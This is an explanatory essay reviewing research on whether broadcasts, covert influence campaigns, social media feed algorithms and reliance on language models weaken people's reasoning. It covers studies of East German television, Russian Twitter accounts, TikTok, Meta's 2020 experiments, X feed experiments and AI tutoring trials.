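During the Cold War, most East Germans could watch West German television, which carried news their communist government would have preferred to hide. Hills and distance kept the signal from reaching most of the Dresden district, which other East Germans nicknamed the "valley of the clueless". Many scholars assumed that Western broadcasts had undermined support for communism.

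Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, found that West German television strengthened East Germans' attachment to their country rather than weakening it. They used a survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, conducted by an East German research institute less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell. In the Dresden district, 64% never watched West German television, compared with 2% elsewhere. Kern and Hainmueller estimate that watching it raised agreement with statements such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany" by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale.

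They argue that people watched mainly for entertainment, which made a dull life more bearable. Viewers were noticeably more satisfied with how they could spend their free time. Official records support this account. Within the Dresden district, counties without Western television had about 6 applications to emigrate per 1,000 residents, compared with 2.8 in counties with at least partial reception. In the town of Weissenberg, where residents had illegally put up a satellite dish, the mayor and local party officials pleaded with the authorities to leave it alone, saying that people had become more content and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. In August 1988 the party leadership legalised almost all private satellite dishes.

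East Germans may have hidden their real views from the survey, even though they answered anonymously and put their forms in a sealed urn. This would distort the result only if people in Dresden were more or less afraid than people elsewhere. A bigger weakness is that the main comparison depends on one district, Dresden, which could have been unusual in ways the researchers did not measure. They found a similar effect when they replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a northern town with poor reception, but had only 167 respondents there.

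West Germany broadcast uncensored news into East Germany for decades, and the clearest measured effect was that young viewers became a little more loyal to the government the news criticised. Protests still brought that government down in the autumn of 1989, but Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, in *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, found no evidence that Western television had played an important part in mobilising the protesters. Both findings count against the idea that a government can reliably weaken a rival by broadcasting into it.

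### Russian accounts on Twitter

Unlike broadcasters, the people behind covert online campaigns hide who they are and have to compete with everything else in a user's feed. The best-known example is the work of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 presidential election.

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) compared users' exposure to the agency's accounts with their attitudes and votes. A small share of users received most of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

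Totals can be misleading when exposure is uneven. Suppose one user in a hundred sees 500 posts from a campaign and everyone else sees one. The average is about six posts each, although nobody sees six. If the heavy users already support the campaign's preferred candidate, most views of its posts come from people whose votes it could not change.

The study does not rule out Russian influence on the election. Fewer than 80,000 votes in three states, about 0.06% of all votes cast, decided the result, and no survey could detect a shift that small. Eady and colleagues also studied only one platform and one part of the Russian effort. Russian military intelligence separately stole emails from Democratic Party officials and had them published, and American journalists reported on them for weeks. The emails were largely genuine, which makes them an information hazard from the Democrats' point of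 view and malinformation in Wardle and Derakhshan's sense. They reached the public mostly through ordinary news, so counting exposure to Russian accounts would miss nearly all their effect.

### Exaggerating the threat

"Active measures" is the old Soviet term for covert political operations, including disinformation. In *Active Measures*, his 2020 history of these operations, the political scientist Thomas Rid warns against overreacting to disinformation and overestimating its effects, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

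According to the Internet Governance Project, which also reviewed the book, the Russian messages on Facebook failed to split American society, but the long argument about Russian collusion that followed helped the attackers much more. Exposing an operation can prolong its effects by giving it new publicity and reopening the quarrel it was meant to inflame. People who describe a weak campaign as a triumph also help the attacker, because citizens who believe that foreigners can easily swing an election have less reason to accept the result.

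The effects of broadcasts and influence campaigns are easy to exaggerate because they are hard to measure. Wanless (2020), in *On Disinformation*, notes that this is true even when there is good evidence of who ran a campaign. Many people also have a reason to overstate the effects. An intelligence agency wants credit for its work, a losing candidate wants an explanation for the loss, and a company that sells protection against disinformation wants customers.

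But Rid's claim is hard to test too. Nobody has measured how much of Americans' mistrust came from the debate about Russia and how much from other quarrels. Voters may also trust officials less if they later learn that those officials hid a foreign campaign from them. A government can reduce both dangers by publishing what it knows about a campaign's reach when it discloses the campaign.

Official assessments still tend to count activity. The European Union's diplomatic service reported in March 2025 that it had examined 505 incidents of foreign information manipulation over roughly a year, involving about 38,000 accounts, websites and other channels. These figures show that foreign governments are trying hard, but they do not measure how many people saw the material or changed their minds.

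In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in earlier polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election after a surge of promotion on TikTok. The president released intelligence documents that described a coordinated campaign and pointed to a foreign state, and two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Romanian journalists later reported that a mainstream party had paid for some of the online promotion. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many votes the campaign changed. Its largest certain effect was the annulment, which Romania's own court ordered. The judges may have been right to protect the vote, but many of Georgescu's supporters concluded that the state had stolen the election from them.

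### Was TikTok a weapon?

In April 2024 the United States passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, sold the app's American business. The government alleged that China could force ByteDance to hand over data about TikTok's 170 million American users, which could help it blackmail or recruit people. It also alleged that China could secretly order the company to change the feed algorithm to show Americans more content that suited Beijing and less that didn't.

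There was some public evidence for the first danger. ByteDance had admitted in 2022 that employees had looked at American journalists' data while trying to find out who was leaking company information. The evidence for secret manipulation was weaker. In the court of appeals, the government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what people in the United States saw. It argued that China had the means to do so, and that outsiders would find it very hard to notice any manipulation.

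The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, relying on the danger to users' data. The justices found that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, so they did not need to decide whether the fear of manipulation would have justified it. They used only the public record, not the classified evidence the government had submitted. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed the Court's refusal to endorse the manipulation argument, because what one person calls covert manipulation another may call editorial judgement. The ruling is therefore poor evidence that TikTok was a propaganda weapon, although people often cite it as if the Court had found that it was.

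Researchers outside TikTok have looked for signs that it manipulates what users see. The Network Contagion Research Institute, an American group that studies online manipulation, reported in 2025 that searches for subjects such as Tibet and Tiananmen returned less material critical of China on TikTok than on Instagram or YouTube. It also reported that heavy TikTok users had a better opinion of China's record on human rights. These findings are consistent with manipulation, but TikTok's users are younger and may post about different things, and people who already liked China might have spent more time on the app. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need access to the algorithm or an experiment that randomly assigned people to use TikTok.

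TikTok went offline in the United States for several hours on the weekend the ban took effect. Donald Trump, who became president the next day, ordered officials not to enforce the law and extended the delay several times during 2025. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American app's data and recommendation algorithm. The technology company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each own 15% of the venture, and ByteDance kept just under 20%.

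Within days, some users were accusing the new owners of hiding posts that criticised Trump. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre. Users could not check this explanation, just as they had been unable to check ByteDance's assurances about China. The sale changed who could secretly adjust the feed but did not make such adjustments easier to detect.

### When media had large effects

Propaganda seems to do most damage where people are already hostile or afraid. RTLM broadcast during a civil war, days after the president's assassination, to a population with a history of ethnic violence. Danning describes a similar finding from Nazi Germany, where antisemitic radio increased denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism but reduced them where antisemitism had been weak.

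Propaganda also seems to have less effect where people can get news elsewhere. Yanagizawa-Drott found that RTLM's effect was about half as strong where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher, and the results for literacy were similar. One plausible reason is that people who could read had access to independent newspapers. Places with more schooling may also have had other advantages, though he controlled for wealth. Americans on Twitter in 2016 had far more news sources than Rwandan villagers, and Russian posts were a tiny part of what they saw.

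RTLM also had armed militias to act on its broadcasts. They could turn a few listeners' anger into violence in villages that had never received the station. The Internet Research Agency had no such force in the United States, although its staff persuaded some Americans to attend rallies.

None of these conditions was present in Italy, which was at peace and had a large state broadcaster with plenty of news. Mediaset's influence took years of viewing to develop and appeared only among children and older people, who watched the most television. The effect was much smaller than in Rwanda, but it lasted almost two decades after the difference in reception ended.

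These cases are too few to support a general rule, and they may exaggerate what media can do, since researchers are more likely to study a notorious radio station than a forgotten one. Still, they suggest that Mediaset is a better first comparison for TikTok than RTLM is. Many TikTok users are young and have watched it for hours a day over several years. Any harm from this would not require instructions from Beijing and could occur just as easily under an American owner with the same algorithm.

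## Has social media made societies reason worse?

In *Why the Past 10 Years of American Life Have Been Uniquely Stupid* (Haidt, 2022), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt compared the United States to the biblical city of Babel, whose people lost their common language and could no longer work together. According to RNZ's *The reason why America has become 'uniquely stupid'* (2022), he argues that social media has made the country's institutions stupid, not that individual Americans have become less intelligent. Social media lets people intimidate each other, he thinks, and those who fear a public attack stop dissenting and asking questions. This resembles Kuran's preference falsification, except that people fear other users instead of a government.

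Researchers have mostly tested simpler claims about individuals. Social media might make people believe more false things, know less about politics, dislike supporters of the opposing party more (affective polarisation), or lose the attention and reasoning skill they need to judge claims. One of these outcomes can improve while another worsens. Someone who reads political posts all day may know more about an election and also dislike the other side more. Dislike is not an error in itself, but it weakens collective reasoning if people reject accurate corrections because an opponent made them.

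### Paying people to leave Facebook

The most direct test is to pay some users to stay off social media. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of them $150 each to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the American presidential election. The rest got $25 to stay off for the first week only, so the experiment measures the effect of five more weeks away. On a typical day in those five weeks, 15 to 20% of the first group used the platform, compared with nearly 90% of the second.

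Leaving Facebook made people slightly worse informed about the news. Their ability to tell real recent events, such as a foiled plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan, from invented ones fell by about 0.1 standard deviations. They also seemed a little better at rejecting false stories, such as the claim that millions of ballots were fraudulent, but this gain was only 0.04 standard deviations and was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. (Someone who tests 20 outcomes can expect about one to look significant by luck.) College graduates scored more than half a standard deviation higher than other people on both tests. Facebook apparently exposes its users to both news and falsehoods, and leaving it changes their overall knowledge very little.

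Affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations among people who left either platform, which was also not statistically significant. Their views on issues such as immigration and their confidence in the election hardly changed, and Allcott and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. It is surprising that confidence hardly changed, because claims of fraud were spreading widely on social media at the time. The clearest change was that people who left posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions, though they were no less likely to vote.

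Among people who left Facebook and let the researchers track their phones, about a quarter of the time saved went to other social media and news apps, nearly all of it to social media. The experiment therefore compares using Facebook with a mixture of Instagram, YouTube and other activities, not with using no social media. The participants were also an unusual group, since Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the study. The researchers gave more weight to under-represented groups, but people willing to leave Facebook for $150 may care less about it than other users do.

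An earlier experiment led by Allcott gave critics of Facebook more support. Before the 2018 midterm elections, people who left Facebook for about a month became 0.10 standard deviations less polarised on political issues, and again knew less about the news. Allcott and colleagues suggest that leaving may have had less effect in 2020 because a presidential campaign reaches people through many other channels, or because the two surveys asked about different issues.

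In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left Facebook for a week became more hostile to other ethnic groups. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) cites the disagreement between this finding and the 2018 result as typical of the field. A person whose neighbours all belong to one ethnic group may meet members of other groups mainly online, so leaving Facebook can end friendly contact as well as exposure to propaganda.

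### Changing the feed in 2020

Allcott's 2020 experiment was part of a larger collaboration between Meta and outside academics, which *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024) called unprecedented. Meta's researchers helped run the experiments, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication. Several of the experiments kept people on the platforms and changed what they saw.

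*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which some Facebook and Instagram users were given a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political knowledge, affective polarisation and views on issues did not change significantly.

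Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the fear that people are trapped in "echo chambers", where they hear only from those who agree with them. For some of the 23,377 Facebook users in the study, they gave less prominence to posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Such posts made up 36% of what these users saw, compared with 54% in the control group. These users also saw less uncivil language and less content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. After three months, they were no less polarised than the control group and no less likely to believe false claims.

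In Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, one of the researchers discusses another of the experiments, which removed reshared posts. People then saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but their opinions did not measurably change.

Facebook feeds contain little politics, which may be one reason these changes had so little effect on attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues found that political posts and news each made up about 7% of what the median American user saw. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources, so strong echo chambers were less common than critics had feared.

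### Did Meta change the experiment?

Meta altered Facebook's algorithm while the study was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues note in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the company made 63 emergency changes to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a different set of Facebook data, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% around this time. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. The emergency changes may explain part of this difference, so readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation. According to University College Dublin, the feed resumed promoting a higher share of untrustworthy news in March 2021.

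Guess and colleagues replied in a letter to *Science*. Their original paper had warned that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but it did not mention the emergency changes. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as its independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

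The objection seriously weakens the finding about untrustworthy content, but it is less of a problem for the finding that attitudes stayed the same. Meta made most of the known changes in response to the aftermath of the vote, and Allcott and colleagues found almost no change in attitudes among people who had been off Facebook until election day. But the public still does not know exactly when Meta made most of the 63 changes or what each one did. Although the academics had registered their plans in advance, Meta could change what they were studying without telling anyone.

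Results from studies of platforms also go out of date. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger writes that he has lost confidence in one-off field experiments on online behaviour because the knowledge they produce "decays too rapidly". In 2020, Facebook mostly showed people posts from friends, pages and groups they had chosen. A feed of strangers' videos selected by an algorithm could affect them differently.

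### Newer experiments on X

Researchers have since found effects on X, formerly Twitter. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment conducted without the platform's help. The researchers asked 1,256 people to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved these posts down for one group and added more of them for another, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

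In an experiment on X, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 0-to-100 scale, and those who saw more felt about two degrees cooler. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), equates this with roughly three years of the long-term rise in American partisan dislike. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, though not in the survey afterwards. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Northeastern University quotes Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, as stressing that they removed no posts, because doing so might have raised concerns about censorship.

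The estimates are imprecise. The true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anything from almost zero to four degrees. Participants answered the final survey the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long any change in their feelings lasted.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own feed algorithm. In the summer of 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, the researchers randomly assigned users to one or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Those who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative opinions by about 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.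 Users who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed did not change their opinions.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute this difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative activists, and some users who had just switched it on began to follow them. People who already had the algorithm were probably following such accounts before the experiment, and kept seeing their posts after turning it off. But the two groups may also have differed to begin with. The finding that the algorithm changed opinions is based on about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed, perhaps because they wanted more control over what they read.

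A move towards conservative opinions, like a vote for Forza Italia, is not evidence of worse reasoning. Affective polarisation did not change. The finding about news is more relevant to collective reasoning. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the algorithmic one, while the activists' share rose from about 22% to 27%. Users who see less reporting and more campaigning could end up less well informed, but the researchers did not test what people knew.

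Ranking posts by engagement (likes, replies and shares) seems to favour hostile content on other networks too. Northwestern University's *Engagement-based algorithms amplify outrage and toxic political content* (2026) describes a study of Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, over eight weeks around the 2024 election. This ranking amplified toxic and moralised political posts, and a fairly simple redesign reduced the effect without spoiling users' experience.

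### Why the experiments disagree

Piccardi and colleagues changed people's exposure to the kind of post most likely to make them dislike opponents. The Meta experiments made much less targeted changes. Nyhan and colleagues, for example, reduced exposure to everything from like-minded sources, including friends' holiday photographs as well as attacks on the other party.

X users also see far more politics than Facebook users. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, about a third of the posts people viewed concerned politics or social issues, although the researchers had excluded anyone whose feed contained hardly any such posts. On Facebook in 2020, the share was closer to 7%.

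Another difference is that the Meta researchers took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years. If it had already changed whom they followed or what they believed, removing it for three months might not reverse the change. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they turned X's algorithm off, but they did find one when they turned it on.

The results also conflict less than they seem, because all the effects are small. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. At that rate, the three years' worth of change in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment is about 0.06 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 or more, so they could have missed a change of 0.06. The drop of 0.03 among people who left Facebook, if it was real,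 would equal about a year and a half of the trend. These conversions are rough because the researchers measured polarisation in different ways, but they make it misleading to say that one group found an effect and the other found none.

Brief exposure may also have different effects from long-term use. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that posts selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm left users with a worse opinion of their political opponents than posts from a chronological timeline did. Users reported these reactions to single posts, and the reactions could add up over years or fade within minutes. On YouTube, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that short-term exposure to one-sided recommendations did little to polarise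 viewers.

### How much misinformation do people see?

Experiments on feeds cover only a few platforms, mostly in the United States. In 2023 Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, Lisa Oswald and others published a review of almost 500 studies of digital media and politics from around the world. Many linked social media to more political participation and knowledge, and at least as many linked it to polarisation and the success of populist parties. The benefits appeared more often in autocracies and new democracies, and the harms more often in established democracies, possibly because social media adds more to what people can learn where the state controls the press. Haidt cited an early version of the review to support his case, but its findings on participation and knowledge count against a general claim that social media makes societies reason worse.

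Most of these studies report correlations, which may arise because people who are already angry about politics spend more time online. Ceren Budak, Duncan Watts and three co-authors argued in *Nature* in 2024 that most people see little false or extreme content, and that a small minority who actively look for it see most of it. They also argued that commentators blame algorithms for exposure that users seek out. Reissman (2024), in *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online*, summarises them as concluding that misinformation exists but is less pervasive than pundits and the press suggest. Russian posts on Twitter in 2016 had a similarly concentrated audience.

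Critics replied that a small audience can still do a lot of harm. Only a few thousand people stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, after months of false claims that the election had been stolen. Bagchi and colleagues add that Budak and her co-authors drew on the Meta experiments, in which Facebook's emergency changes may have made the algorithm look better than it usually was. These replies weaken the conclusion that misinformation does little damage, though they don't show that most people see much of it.

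The answer also depends on what counts as misinformation. In another 2024 paper, Jennifer Allen, Watts and David Rand compared Facebook stories about COVID-19 vaccines that fact-checkers had flagged as false with unflagged stories that might still discourage vaccination. More than 50 million people saw one unflagged story, a *Chicago Tribune* report about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. The report was accurate, but many readers probably inferred that the vaccine had killed him, which nobody had established. Allen and her colleagues estimated that the unflagged stories reduced willingness to be vaccinated 46 times as much as the flagged ones did, mainly because far more people saw them.

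This figure is a prediction, made by testing headlines on survey participants and multiplying the effects by the number of views. The researchers did not observe who was vaccinated. Still, it suggests that counting only false stories misses much of what could mislead a population. A platform that removed every false post would have left up the report about the doctor, which was an information hazard in Bostrom's sense.

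Better data could settle part of this dispute, but platforms control most of the data. *Misinformed about misinformation* reports that they have become more reluctant to share it. Meta, for example, shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to track how posts spread. Misinformation can also be profitable for parties, governments and platforms, so some of them have a reason to prefer that the dispute stay unsettled.

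### Attention and reading skill

People who can't concentrate on an argument will struggle to judge it, however accurate their news is. Short videos, such as those on TikTok and Instagram, are often blamed for poor concentration. *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Lan Nguyen and colleagues, pooled the results of 71 studies with about 98,000 participants. Heavier use of short videos was associated with poorer attention, with a correlation of −0.38. This means that differences in use could account statistically for about 14% of the differences in attention.

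That is a strong association by the standards of this subject, but most of the studies measured both at the same time. Videos might damage attention, people who find it hard to concentrate might prefer short videos, or lack of sleep might cause both. Many of the studies also asked about addictive use, and someone who says they can't stop watching is already partly reporting poor self-control.

In an experiment reported in 2025 by Noah Castelo and colleagues, people who blocked the internet on their phones for two weeks, but could still call and text, did better on a computer test of sustained attention. This suggests that constant access reduces concentration and that at least some of the loss is reversible. But participants knew what they were giving up, many did not keep the block on throughout, and the block covered email, maps and news as well as social media.

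The best evidence on the skills of whole populations comes from the Survey of Adult Skills, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. In the literacy test, people had to find, understand and evaluate information in texts, which is close to what a citizen has to do with a news report. The results, published in December 2024, showed that over roughly a decade average literacy rose significantly only in Finland and Denmark, and stagnated or fell elsewhere.

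The decline happened while social media was spreading, but over the same period populations aged, more adults took the test in a second language, and schools changed. Finns and Danes use social media heavily too, so use alone cannot explain why their scores rose while others fell. Numeracy also improved in eight countries, which would be odd if shrinking attention were the main cause, since arithmetic also takes concentration. Researchers would learn more by checking whether literacy fell further among people or regions that took up social media earlier, a similar comparison to the one Durante and colleagues made for Italian television.

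### What short experiments can miss

Even a perfect experiment on individuals might miss an effect on a whole society. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the problem to an electricity grid. If engineers increase demand at a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and the lights stay on. If they increase it at many, the whole grid fails, including the substations they left alone. In both cases, the substations with increased demand look the same as the others, so a careless observer would conclude that demand doesn't cause blackouts.

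Users of a social network also affect each other. Someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared. Politicians and journalists may write angrier posts because angry posts get more attention, and people without accounts then hear the same language on television. This is a form of the selection among ideas that Alexander described.

Suppose social media made everyone five points more hostile on a 100-point scale, one point through their own feeds and four through its effect on the people around them. A person who left would become only one point less hostile, so an experiment comparing people who left with people who stayed would show a one-point effect when the true effect was five.

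Studies in which people briefly stop using social media have a similar problem, because they can miss its long-term effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a long-time user of Duolingo, a language-learning app, would still speak the language after a week without it, but this wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. The early effects of stopping can even be the opposite of the long-term ones. Smokers who quit for two weeks are often irritable and gain weight, so a study that ended then might make smoking look good for them.

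To get round these problems, some researchers compare whole regions that got fast internet or social media early with regions that got it later. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that such studies fairly consistently link social media to more hate crimes, lower trust and more support for populists. This is stronger evidence of harm than the experiments on individuals. But some of the studies measure internet access in general rather than social media, and lower trust can be a sign of better information. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that confidence in governments fell as mobile internet spread across more than 100 countries. This was partly because people learned about real corruption, so their beliefs about their rulers may have become more accurate.

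The effects that experiments miss could also be good. In the example of the 100-point scale, people's own feeds might make them one point more hostile, while friends who passed on corrections or introduced them to people they wouldn't otherwise have met might make them one point less hostile. The total effect would be zero, but an experiment on individuals would still find an increase of one point, just as it would in the society where the true effect is five.

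Anyone who says that experiments can't detect the real damage therefore has to make another prediction that researchers can check. For instance, if social media were the main cause of affective polarisation, polarisation should have risen in most countries where people use these platforms heavily. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro examined 12 wealthy democracies over four decades and found that it rose in six and fell in six. The rise was steepest in the United States, where it began well before Facebook existed. Social media might still worsen polarisation in countries with two hostile parties, but it is unlikely to be the main cause everywhere.

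Haidt's claim about institutions is harder still to test with these experiments, since a professor who leaves Twitter can still be afraid of what others will post about her. None of the experiments measured whether people had stopped disagreeing with their colleagues. Meade and Stasavage could study this at the Federal Reserve because its committee kept records of dissent before and after it began publishing the transcripts. Universities and newspapers rarely keep such records, but researchers could look for similar ones in city council minutes or company board votes.

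## Does relying on language models weaken people's own thinking?

Broadcasts and feeds change what people see and hear. A language model can also do some of their thinking, by solving an equation, summarising a report or deciding who was right in a quarrel. Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing mental work to a tool. People did this long before computers, with shopping lists and maps.

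Offloading a task to a tool can improve someone's results while making them worse at the task without the tool. Suppose a bookkeeper makes 50 mistakes per 1,000 invoices by hand. Her firm buys an AI system that makes 20, and she catches 15 of those, so 5 get through. After a few years she is out of practice and catches only 5 of the 20, so 15 get through. That is still fewer than the original 50, but three times as many as when she could check the system properly. If the system broke down, she would now make 80 mistakes by hand, and the firm would be worse off than if it had never bought the system.

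Losing some skills hardly matters. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They do not count this as a loss of power, because the person can still see the world accurately and act on their own values. Losing the ability to judge evidence matters more, because people need it to decide when to trust a language model.

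The worry dates back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BC, in which Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who is offered the invention of writing. The king objects that people will stop using their memories and will seem wise without being so. He may have been right about memory, since hardly anyone now learns long poems by heart, though people often cite the story to show that fears about new tools are foolish. Writing was still worth adopting because it let people store and compare far more than they could remember. A society can therefore lose a skill and reason better overall, but this does not guarantee that every later tool will be as beneficial. Unlike books, language models can also be used to judge whether an argument is sound, which readers would otherwise have to work out for themselves.

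### Practising with help, then working alone

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and pupils practised problems on it and then took an exam without books or laptops.

Some classes practised with GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same language model but had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Teachers had also given it correct solutions and common mistakes. The rest had only their notes and textbooks.

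| Group | Average practice score | Average exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower in the exam than those who had practised without AI, but they did not think they had learned less. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores about the same. In both groups, practice work alone was a very poor measure of what pupils had learned.

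GPT Base gave the right answer only about half the time, but its mistakes do not seem to explain most of the damage. Its users did not do clearly worse in the exam on topics where its reasoning was wrong more often. Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used it as a "crutch"; their most common message was "What is the answer?" If so, a more accurate model would raise practice scores further without solving the problem.

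Pupils took the exam straight after the practice, so the results show that they failed to learn some of that day's material, not that they lost skills they already had.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. In the larger of its maths experiments, 585 people worked through fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used it got 71% right, compared with 77% for the others. An earlier version of the experiment found a much larger gap, but it had probably excluded more of the weaker participants from the group without AI than from the group with it.

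In that experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They got 65% right once it was gone, while those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. The people who asked for answers also skipped more problems. The groups had all done about equally well on a short test at the start, but those with AI chose how to use it, so the people who asked for answers may have cared less. Nobody earned more for a correct answer, so participants had little reason to keep trying. A third experiment also found worse performance after AI help, this time on reading comprehension, which is closer than fractions to what citizens do when they judge a news story.

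### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to check an AI system's work.

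The programmers with AI did not finish significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The researchers watched screen recordings and grouped the programmers by how they had used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two others, who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result, scored 86%. These groups are far too small for the exact figures to mean much.

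In two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. The researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and check screen recordings. Experiments without such checks may underestimate the effect of AI, because some people in the comparison group are secretly using it.

Two other experiments had similar results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had ChatGPT did better on coding problems but remembered less about them 48 hours later. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people solving logic puzzles asked for help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Most chatbots are free or cheap and always available, so little discourages people from asking them for help in daily life.

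### When AI helps people learn

Other experiments have found clear benefits. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They allowed AI in a random half of the sessions. In a test without AI immediately afterwards, students from those sessions scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote better essays without help.

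Most students who used AI used it as a tutor, mainly by asking it to explain things. Only 9% of users mostly had it do the work for them. Those students handed in better essays on the first day, but their advantage had disappeared a week later.

Greg Kestin and colleagues found a larger gain in a Harvard physics course. In a randomised trial published in 2025, 194 students learned one topic in class and another at home with an AI tutor. The classes were already good, with students working through problems together. Even so, the typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, judging by tests before and after each lesson, and most spent less time on the lesson than they did in class. The researchers had carefully designed the tutor to lead students through a problem one step at a time, and had given it correct solutions to draw on. But they tested students right after each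 lesson, on only two topics, so the trial gives little evidence of what students remembered months later.

Even fixed explanations can help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a study of 274 people in which scores rose by 17% for those given maths help written by ChatGPT and by 1.85% for those given no help.

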